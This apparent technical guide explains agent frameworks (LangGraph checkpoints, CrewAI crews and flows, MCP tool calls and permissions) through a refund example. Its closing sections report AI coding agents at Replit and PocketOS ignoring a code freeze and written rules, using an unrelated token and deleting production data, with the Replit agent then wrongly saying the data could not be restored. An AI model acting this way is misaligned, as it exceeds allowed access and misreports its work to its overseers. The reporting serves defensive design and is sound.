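LangGraph saves checkpoints under a thread ID, which the developer must supply with each run. If the ID has been used before, the run continues from the saved state; otherwise it starts with an empty state. A support desk could use the ticket number as the ID. If its software instead generated a random ID for each retry, LangGraph would start the ticket from the beginning, and the customer could receive a second refund. Information that should outlast one ticket, such as a customer's preferred language,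 belongs in a store, LangGraph's separate system for data shared across threads.

The checkpointer determines where LangGraph saves the data. `InMemorySaver` keeps it in the running program's memory, so it is lost when the program stops. LangChain recommends this checkpointer for experiments, along with one that uses SQLite, a small database stored in a single file. For production, it recommends Postgres (a full database server) or Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB.

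### When LangGraph writes to storage

Even with a database, a checkpoint helps only if LangGraph has finished writing it before the crash. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings that trade speed for safety.

| Setting | When LangGraph saves | If the server stops just after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run ends, fails with an error or pauses for a person | The record of the refund is lost |
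| `async` | While the next round is running | The record is probably safe, but may be lost |
| `sync` | Before the next round starts | The record is safe once the email step has started |

`exit` is the fastest and suits a run that the company can repeat without harm, such as summarising a document. `sync` is the sensible choice for refunds. It adds a wait for the database after each round, usually a short one compared with a model call.

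### Recovery after a crash

Suppose the refund graph uses Postgres and `sync`, and the server stops while `email` is running. When a new server is up, the support software runs the second call below:

```python
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "ticket-8821"}}
request = {"customer": 4471, "searches": 0}

app.invoke(request, config, durability="sync")   # the server stops here
app.invoke(None, config, durability="sync")      # on the new server
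```

Passing `None` instead of a request makes LangGraph continue the saved run. It loads the checkpoint from round 3, finds that `email` comes next, and runs that node without repeating the lookups, the decision or the refund. LangGraph does not make this second call on its own, so the support software has to detect that ticket 8821 is unfinished.

How much LangGraph recovers depends on when the server stopped:

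| Server stops during | What LangGraph has saved | What runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after `find_charges` has finished | The input and the output of `find_charges` | `find_orders` |
| `refund` | Everything up to the choice of charge B | `refund`, from its first line |
| `email` | Everything up to the refund's ID | `email`, from its first line |

The second row is the dangerous one. LangGraph writes checkpoints between rounds, not in the middle of a node, so under any durability setting, a checkpoint can't show whether the payment provider had already sent the €480. LangChain says that checkpoints don't protect payments and emails, and leaves it to the application to make them safe to repeat.

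A developer can give a node a retry policy, which runs it again after certain failures. Since version 1.2, a developer can also add an error handler, which takes over once the retries run out. In the refund graph, a handler could pass the ticket to a person. Retrying `find_charges` is harmless, but retrying `refund` carries the same risk as restarting it after a crash.

Planned restarts are easier. Since version 1.2, the support software can have LangGraph finish the current round, save a checkpoint and stop. If `refund` is running, it will finish, provided the server's shutdown process waits long enough.

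### Costs and benefits of the graph

The most obvious drawback of a graph is the extra design work. The plain loop in the first section needed seven lines, while the refund graph needs a state definition, a routing function and seven edges, besides its nodes. Pearson and colleagues argue that this work is worthwhile when a run has to pause and resume, when the next step depends on recorded facts such as a risk level, when failures need a repair route, or when someone will later want to know which path the run took and why. For a short sequence of calls with no branches, they recommend a plain loop. Their guide contains worked examples rather than measurements, but the advice fits the refund case, where a record of each step matters more than short code.

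Developers also have to keep the state in a form that LangGraph can write to storage, such as text, numbers, dates and messages. LangGraph can't store an open connection to the payment system, so the developer passes it to the nodes separately, through what LangGraph calls runtime context. Some other objects, such as tables from the Pandas data library, need an extra setting before LangGraph can store them.

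Storage can grow quickly too. By default, every checkpoint contains the full value of every field. If each round adds one message to a conversation, the checkpoints from 200 rounds hold 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 messages in total. A newer option, `DeltaChannel`, stores only each round's additions, or 200 messages in this example, but it is still in beta and makes reading slower because LangGraph has to rebuild the list. *Safe to Resume?* also notes that LangGraph sets no default limit on how long it keeps checkpoints, so a support desk's customer data accumulates until someone deletes it. LangGraph can encrypt checkpoints if the developer supplies a key.

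Saved runs also limit how the code can change later. If the team renames the `refund` node to `send_refund` while a refund is waiting for a supervisor's approval, the run will fail when it resumes because LangGraph looks up the next node by name. Renaming a field in the state loses its saved value, but adding nodes or fields is safe.

The benefit is a history the company can inspect. If a customer complains about a refund, staff can list the thread's checkpoints and see which charges the run found, which one the model picked and when. They can also correct a field and let the run continue. LangGraph then adds a new checkpoint and leaves the old ones unchanged.

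### Temporal and other durable-execution engines

Durable execution means saving a program's progress so that it can continue after a failure. General-purpose engines for it, such as Temporal, exist outside AI. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes Temporal as recording every step in a history that only grows, and recovering by replay. After a crash, Temporal runs the workflow code again from the start and fills in the recorded results of finished steps, whereas LangGraph loads its latest checkpoint and continues from there. Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning it makes the same choices every time, so model calls and payments have to go into separate functions called activities.

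Developers can use Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, still a pre-release, to run LangGraph nodes as activities and handle their retries and timeouts. In the refund graph, each node would have to state where it runs, and `next_step` would have to be an asynchronous function. The graph would no longer need a database checkpointer, because Temporal keeps the record. Nodes running as activities lose access to LangGraph's stores, and very long runs can reach Temporal's limit on history size.

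*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing a framework by how the application will run. A chatbot has to respond quickly because someone is waiting. A system that handles incoming email may wait hours or days for approval, and must be able to resume on a different machine. LangGraph with Postgres can handle such a wait, but the company has to build the part that finds interrupted runs and restarts them. Temporal does that itself, but it adds another service to operate and has stricter rules for the code. A company that already uses Temporal for its payments has good reason to run the refund agent there as well. For a team with one support agent, LangGraph and Postgres are probably enough. Temporal does not remove the danger in the `refund` node, because an activity that fails partway also starts again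 from its beginning.

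## How CrewAI divides work among agents, and when that helps

CrewAI lets a developer start by describing a team, with a role for each agent and a list of jobs, whereas a LangGraph developer starts from steps and the data that passes between them. The three-step refund is small enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of using a team.

### Agents, tasks and crews

An agent in CrewAI has a role, a goal and a backstory, all of which are text for the model to read. A backstory such as "you never refund without proof" may influence the model, but no code enforces it. The developer also chooses each agent's tools and can choose its model. Each task must have a description and an expected output. A crew combines agents and tasks with a process, which determines how work moves between them. The default process, sequential, runs tasks in the order listed.

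Here is the refund as a sequential crew of three:

```python
investigator = Agent(
    role="Billing investigator",
    goal="Find charges that customers paid twice",
    backstory="You read payment records with care.",
    tools=[find_charges])
clerk = Agent(
    role="Refund clerk",
    goal="Refund confirmed duplicates",
    backstory="You handle refunds for a support desk.",
    tools=[issue_refund])
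writer = Agent(
    role="Customer correspondent",
    goal="Tell customers what happened to their money",
    backstory="You write short, friendly emails.",
    tools=[send_email])

find = Task(
    description="Request: {request} Find the duplicate charge.",
    expected_output="Charge ID, amount, reason and any doubts",
    agent=investigator)
refund = Task(
    description="Request: {request} Refund the duplicate charge.",
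    expected_output="Refund ID and amount, or why there was no refund",
    agent=clerk, context=[find])
email = Task(
    description="Request: {request} Email the customer the result.",
    expected_output="The text of the email",
    agent=writer, context=[find, refund])

crew = Crew(agents=[investigator, clerk, writer],
            tasks=[find, refund, email],
            process=Process.sequential)
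crew.kickoff(inputs={"request": ticket_text})
```

The single-agent version needs one `Agent` with all three tools and one `Task` that tells it to handle the request.

### What the agents have to pass on

A single agent keeps the customer's message, both charges and the refund confirmation in one context. In the crew, each agent has its own context and receives the outputs of the tasks listed under `context`. The clerk therefore reads the investigator's summary of the payment records but not the records themselves.

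| Handover | What must arrive | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request to all three agents | The customer's full message | Her remark that she no longer uses the email address on file |
| Investigator to clerk | The charge ID, the amount and the reason for calling it a duplicate | The possibility that charge B was for her brother's order |
| Clerk to correspondent | The refund ID, and whether the refund went through | An error from the payment provider, so that the email promises money that never left |

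The `{request}` placeholder deals with the first row by copying the original message into every task. The developer can address the other two rows by requiring output with fixed fields, so that a summary without a charge ID fails validation. CrewAI also supports guardrails, which are functions that check a task's output before the next task starts. If the check fails, the agent tries again, up to three times by default. A guardrail on `find` could reject any charge ID that doesn't exist. A guardrail on `refund` would run after the money had been sent, and the retry could send it again.

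Splitting the work also takes more model calls. Under the same assumptions as the planning comparison, the single agent needs four calls and the sequential crew needs six, because each of the crew's agents makes one call to use its tool and another to report. But each agent has less text to process, and the correspondent has no tool for moving money.

### A run with a manager

CrewAI's other process, hierarchical, puts a manager in charge of the crew. The developer either chooses a model as the manager or supplies a custom manager agent. CrewAI describes the manager as assigning tasks based on what each agent can do, reviewing the outputs and judging whether each task is complete.

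The manager delegates through tools. As CrewAI's *Collaboration* guide explains, any agent with permission to delegate gets two of them, one for handing over a task and one for asking a question. For the refund step, the manager's call might look like this:

```
Delegate work to coworker(
    task="Refund charge B, €480, for customer 4471",
    context="Charges A and B are four minutes apart. B is the duplicate.",
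    coworker="Refund clerk")
```

The whole run goes as follows:

1. The manager reads the first task and the list of agents, and picks the billing investigator.
2. It calls the delegation tool with the task, some context and the investigator's role.
3. The investigator runs its own loop, calls `find_charges` and reports that B is the duplicate.
4. The manager compares the report with the expected output. If the charge ID is missing, it can ask a question or delegate the task again.
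5. It does the same for the refund and the email.
6. Once it judges the last task complete, it gives the final answer.

If the manager makes one call to delegate each task and one to review it, the refund takes 12 model calls, three times as many as with a single agent.

The context in the delegation call is the manager's own summary. The manager above left out the brother's order, so the clerk has no reason to hold the refund. In step 4, the manager can tell whether the clerk's report is complete, but not whether it is correct unless the manager has `find_charges` itself. The manager also reviews the work only after the refund. If the clerk leaves the refund ID out of its report and the manager delegates the task again, the clerk may refund the charge twice.

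If all agents can delegate, they may also pass a task back and forth indefinitely, and CrewAI advises letting only the manager delegate. CrewAI's older *FAQs* for its enterprise product can mislead readers because they describe delegation as on by default, whereas the more recent guide *Hierarchical Process* describes it as off.

### Flows

In a flow, the developer's code decides what runs next. Each step is a function with a marker above it, as in this version of the refund:

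```python
class RefundFlow(Flow[TicketState]):
    @start()
    def look_up(self):
        self.state.charges = find_charges(self.state.customer)

    @router(look_up)
    def choose(self):
        if one_clear_pair(self.state.charges):
            return "duplicate"
        return "unclear"

    @listen("duplicate")
    def refund(self):
        charge = later_charge(self.state.charges)
        self.state.refund_id = issue_refund(charge)

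    @listen(refund)
    def email(self):
        writer.kickoff(f"Email customer {self.state.customer} "
                       f"about refund {self.state.refund_id}.")

    @listen("unclear")
    def investigate(self):
        result = research_crew.kickoff(
            inputs={"request": self.state.request})
        self.state.findings = result.raw
```

`@start` marks where the flow begins. `@router` marks a function that runs after `look_up` and returns a label. `@listen` marks a function that runs when a given label appears or a given function finishes. A function can also wait for any one of several events (`or_`) or for all of them (`and_`). In this flow, no model's output affects whether a refund goes out. A model writes the email, and a crew investigates the unclear cases.

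It is easy to make a function listen for the wrong event. If `email` listened for "duplicate" instead of `refund`, it would start at the same time as the refund. A customer support example from CrewAI has this flaw. The function that handles billing problems and the function that marks the ticket as resolved both listen for the label "billing", so the ticket can be marked as resolved before the billing work has finished.

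A flow can save its state too. The `@persist` marker writes it to a SQLite database by default, and the developer can later restart the flow with the same ID. LangGraph resumes at the next unfinished node, but according to CrewAI's *Flows*, the `@start` functions run whenever a flow begins or resumes. A restored refund flow would therefore look up the charges again and could issue a second refund, unless `refund` first checks whether the saved state already has a `refund_id`. If the flow's ID matches no saved state, the flow starts afresh without an error.

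### Choosing a crew, a flow or both

CrewAI suggests rating a job from 1 to 10 for complexity and for precision, meaning how exact and repeatable the result must be.

| | Low precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | A small crew, for example to brainstorm ideas | A flow that calls a model directly, for example to extract data |
| High complexity | A larger crew, for example to research a market | A flow that runs several crews, for example in a regulated industry |

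The ratings are the developer's judgement, and CrewAI offers no measurements to support the cut-offs. Still, the advice seems right for the refund. It has three steps and little room for error, so by CrewAI's scheme it belongs in a flow, with a crew used only for unclear cases, if at all. That crew should have only tools that read data, so that it can search freely while the flow's code or a person decides on the refund.

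### How multi-agent systems fail

CrewAI presents crews as a way to get "collaborative intelligence" from agents with different specialities. But several agents may not do better than one, and a team can fail in ways that a single agent cannot.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked with expert annotators on the records of 150 runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also released a larger set of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. They sorted the failures into three groups, and the refund crew could suffer from any of them:

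- **System design.** The task descriptions tell both the clerk and the correspondent to make sure the customer gets her money, and both try.
- **Misalignment between agents.** The investigator mentions the brother's order, and the clerk ignores it.
- **Verification.** The manager accepts "refund sent" without a refund ID.

These categories can help a developer find the cause of a bad run, but they can't show whether a single agent would have done better on the same job. A later classification, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has a similar limit. It covers agents that discuss a problem over several rounds and draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer.

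### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. In another, a manager divided the work and combined the results, much as in CrewAI's hierarchical process. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and a fourth combined a manager with some direct discussion among the agents.

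The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much it changed, in relative terms, with two kinds of team.

| Task set | One agent | With a manager | Working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
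| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Across every kind of team and all six task sets, the average change was −0.3%. The figures for software repairs and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each combination had only 20 tasks.

Financial analysis is the best case for using several agents. Success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team led by a manager. The single agent searched merger news, company filings and other sources one after another, but didn't cover enough ground. In the team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered the filings, and a third covered the effect on operations, while the manager combined their findings. These parts hardly depended on each other, and each agent could fill its own context with one kind of source.

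The Minecraft tasks had the opposite structure. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so giving those jobs to separate agents only added messages, which used up the budget for thinking.

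The refund takes three calls in a single chain, so it resembles the wall much more than the merger. A customer's dispute over a year of charges across three accounts is a better candidate for dividing among agents, because a separate agent could search each account.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, but this is a rough guide at best. Agents debating as equals did 6% better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Adding a manager made results worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The researchers' full statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

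The researchers reported that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a manager. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other factors.

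The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they may understate what a team can do for a company willing to pay more. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. In the experiments on building web applications in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total use kept rising as the team grew. This result doesn't show that eight agents build better software than one.

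### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also finish its task but make worse choices than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would already bring the average to $1,445.

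The researchers compared one coding agent with a team of nine, all using the same Claude model. In the team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders shared their files but could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't infer how a team of agents will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how the team did on a different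 task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it would miss patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank by 84%, to 4 points, after adjustment for the three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

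The researchers then tried to improve the team with different arrangements. The table shows how many more of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the plain team did, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |
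| Single agent, for comparison | 24 |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had permission to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and shared it with every coder. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own parts, though it didn't make them test more. Combining the safety lead with the document was also the most reliable approach on the news task, though with Opus 4.6 it left a gap of 8 points. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, a similar pairing with an independent ethics lead worked best for Opus 4.1.

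Several obvious remedies failed to close the sepsis gap. Review by other coders, by separate reviewers or by the manager did not work reliably, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not work either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The manager's review in CrewAI's hierarchical process may also be unreliable, although the study tested only Claude models, and not in CrewAI.

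For the refund crew, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent responsible for the whole ticket. It would need the customer's message, the payment records, a written rule about what counts as a duplicate, and the power to stop the refund. That is nearly everything the single agent had at the start, and for a job this small the single agent is simpler.

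## How agents call tools, and what limits those calls

The €480 leaves the company only when software runs `issue_refund`, whether one agent or a crew handles the ticket. The model writes a tool call for the refund, and the software can reject that call. Whether it does depends on the tool's definition, the code behind the tool and the permissions on the company's payment-system key.

### Defining a tool

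A tool definition has a name, a description and a schema, which lists the arguments and the values each one may take. The model doesn't see the code inside the tool, so it chooses on the strength of these few lines. Here is `issue_refund` in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to AI applications:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one charge. The money cannot be recalled.",
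  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "charge_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the charge, as given by find_charges"
      },
      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["duplicate", "damaged", "other"]}
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
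    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema caps a refund at €500 and accepts only three reasons. The `additionalProperties` line rules out any argument the developer didn't define. The schema has no argument for the customer because the application can supply the customer number for the ticket being processed, which keeps the model from entering the wrong one.

### From call to result

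When the model wants a refund, its reply contains the tool's name and a set of arguments. Some model providers can force the reply to fit the schema, so that the amount is always a whole number. The framework then sends a request to the server that runs the tool. In MCP, leaving out some routine metadata, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
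    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "charge_id": "B",
      "amount_cents": 48000,
      "reason": "duplicate"
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, applies the company's own rules and contacts the payment provider. If the refund goes through, it replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Refund R-17 sent: 48000 cents, charge B"}
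    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `id` matches the reply to the request. The framework adds the text to the context, and the model can write the email on its next pass.

Calls also fail, and the software has to decide what to tell the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist, and a model is less likely to be able to fix it. Execution errors include a payment service that is down, a value out of range and a broken business rule. The server reports these as a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation:

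```json
"result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {"type": "text", "text": "Charge B was 48000 cents. Refund no more than that."}
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

The specification recommends passing execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call. An error such as "Charge B was 48000 cents" is more useful for this than "invalid request" because it includes a specific detail the model can use.

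In the July 2026 version of the specification, a server can also respond to a call by requesting more information. It returns a short form, and the client collects the answers and sends the call again with them attached. A refund server could use this to request an order number when two orders look alike.

### Valid calls that name the wrong charge

All of this checking can succeed and the refund can still be wrong.

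| Mistake in the call | Schema check | Check against payment records |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is "480 euros" | Stops it | Not needed |
| The amount is €4,800 | Stops it, because of the €500 limit | Not needed |
| The charge belongs to another customer | Passes | Stops it |
| The customer already has her money back for charge B | Passes | Stops it |
| Charge B paid for her brother's order | Passes | Passes |

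In the last row, charge B exists, belongs to customer 4471 and is for exactly €480, so the call is valid as far as the payment records show. The evidence against it is in the order records or the customer's message. A developer who anticipates this case can make `issue_refund` look for an order behind each charge and refuse the refund if each has its own. Otherwise, catching the error takes a person, or a model that has read the message carefully.

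### Parallel calls and retries

A model's reply can include several tool calls, and the framework can run them at the same time. This works for looking up charges and orders, but not for issuing the refund and sending the email, because the email depends on the result of the refund.

If two refund calls in one reply run at the same time, each may read the payment records before the other has changed them, so both pass the check for an earlier refund. A developer can avoid this by letting only read-only tools run in parallel.

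Retries can carry a similar risk, depending on what went wrong. If the server rejected the arguments, no money has moved, and the model can safely try again with better ones. If the connection timed out, the money may already have gone, as after a crash in the middle of LangGraph's `refund` node. Repeating the call is then safe only if the tool is idempotent, meaning that several calls have the same effect as one. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

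### Choosing among many tools

A model can choose fairly easily among three tools. A support desk that also connects its shop, warehouse and delivery systems may end up with dozens, including similar ones such as `issue_refund`, `issue_credit` and `cancel_order`. Each tool's definition takes up space in the context, and similar tools make the model more likely to choose the wrong one.

Descriptions also affect which tool an agent chooses in ways that have little to do with the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that poor or misleading descriptions make tool selection unreliable, and that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. A company that gets tool descriptions from suppliers should therefore review them before the model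 uses them, and rewrite any that sound like advertising.

Tool names can also clash, because MCP recommends unique names only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification advises adding a prefix for each server, but warns against using the server's self-reported name as the prefix, since two servers may report the same one.

The simplest remedy is to offer the agent fewer tools. An MCP server may leave out tools that the caller's credentials don't cover. The application can also sort tickets first and offer refund tools only for refund requests.

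How much a shorter list of tools helps depends on the model, the descriptions and how alike the tools are, so an error rate from another company's tools is a poor guide. A team can measure its own error rate with the same kind of replay test as for planners, running a few hundred closed tickets once with three tools and once with the full set. It should count wrong tools and wrong charges separately, because a shorter list won't help the model decide which charge is the duplicate. It should also keep a separate count of repeated calls, which Otani and colleagues found to be common with Gemini-3-Flash.

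### The Model Context Protocol

Without a shared standard, every framework needs its own code for every service. With MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, a payment company, for example, can write one server that works with any MCP client, the part of an AI application that connects to servers. TechInformed reported that Anthropic names ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted MCP. The NSA calls MCP the de facto standard.

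The client requests a server's list of tools and receives definitions like the one above. It passes them to the model, and when the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. A server can notify the client when its list changes, and the new tools become available without anyone rewriting the agent.

According to the NSA, a server that a company already trusts can often change what it does or what data it reaches without a new approval, and users may never be told. A cautious company would keep a copy of the tool definitions it reviewed and disconnect any server whose definitions no longer match, but this wouldn't reveal changes to the code behind an unchanged definition.

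MCP also leaves much of the security to client and server developers. Authorisation is optional, and the NSA reports that many implementations have no authentication. The core specification does not require access tokens to expire or be replaced. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

### Why labels on tools are only hints

An MCP server can attach labels called annotations to a tool. `send_email` shows what they cover:

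| Annotation | What it describes | Default | Accurate value for `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes are destructive, not additive | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call is safe | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | True |

A client might use these annotations to skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. But the server supplies them, and they may be false. The project's maintainers explain in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

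Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the review when he asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

Accurate labels can also mislead. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so `destructiveHint` is false, but the email can't be unsent. The same could be argued for a refund. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive tools would run both of the support agent's irreversible actions without asking.

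By default, a tool with no annotations counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. But many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts in March 2026. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

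Annotations work best when one company runs both the client and the server. The support desk can label its own tools accurately and use the labels in its approval rules. For anything that must be guaranteed, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and services a program can reach.

### Three meanings of an "approved" API

An API is an interface through which programs use a service, such as the payment provider's. If a manager says that the refund API is "approved" for the support agent, this could mean any of the following:

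| Meaning | Who applies it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the tool on its list | The framework | Calls to tools that are not on the list | Other routes to the same service, such as a tool that runs commands |
| A rule permits the call | The company's software | A refund over €500, for example | Requests that don't pass through that software |
| The credential allows it | The payment provider | Any request beyond the credential's rights, whatever route it takes | A wrong refund within those rights |

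A credential is the password, key or token that a program presents to a service. An agent that can run commands and read the payment key can send refunds even without a refund tool, because the payment provider accepts the valid key.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an old "allow" decision can stay in effect after the reasons for it are gone. In its example, an attacker takes over one component of a customer support agent that has broad access. The agent keeps relying on its saved permissions, and the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Similarly, under MCP's guidance on identifiers, a server should check on every call that the caller has the right to use an ID the server handed out, because the ID itself grants no permission. At the support desk, a caller should not be able to refund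 charge B just because it knows the charge's ID.

### The Replit database and an instruction to stop

An instruction in the prompt is not one of the three. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

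Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, responded that it had run unauthorised commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

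The warnings failed because they were only text in the model's context. They may have made a change less likely, but the software would still carry one out if the model generated a tool call for it. The agent had direct access to the live database. SaaStr hadn't realised that Replit was using a single database for both development and live data. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a true freeze on the platform was impossible.

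Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The company responded by separating the development and production databases, restricting the agent to the development one by default, and working on a planning-only mode. Replit now lets the agent read live data through a read-only copy, which would reject changes even if the agent misread an instruction not to touch the live data.

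### The PocketOS token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the live service, which PocketOS hosted with a company called Railway.

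1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
2. To do so it needed a Railway token. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent a single delete command to Railway's API. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.
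4. The volume held the live database, and its backups appeared to go with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API ran the deletion at once, although Railway's dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours so that users could cancel it. The backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway recovered the data, which Crane later confirmed, according to Information Age. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

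The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab says that this token had the widest scope, and lists narrower kinds limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to choose too much access. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have prevented the loss. But Crane's complaint has some force, because Abdelwahab describes tokens that differ in how much of an account they cover and mentions none limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

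Some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and he replied that the agent had found the access itself. This makes little practical difference, because an agent that can run commands can use any credential it can read, including one left in a configuration file for another purpose.

PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Replit's agent was just as definite about the lost data, and it was wrong. Crane and Railway share a better-supported explanation, which is that the token allowed the deletion and the API carried it out immediately.

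### Least privilege for the refund agent

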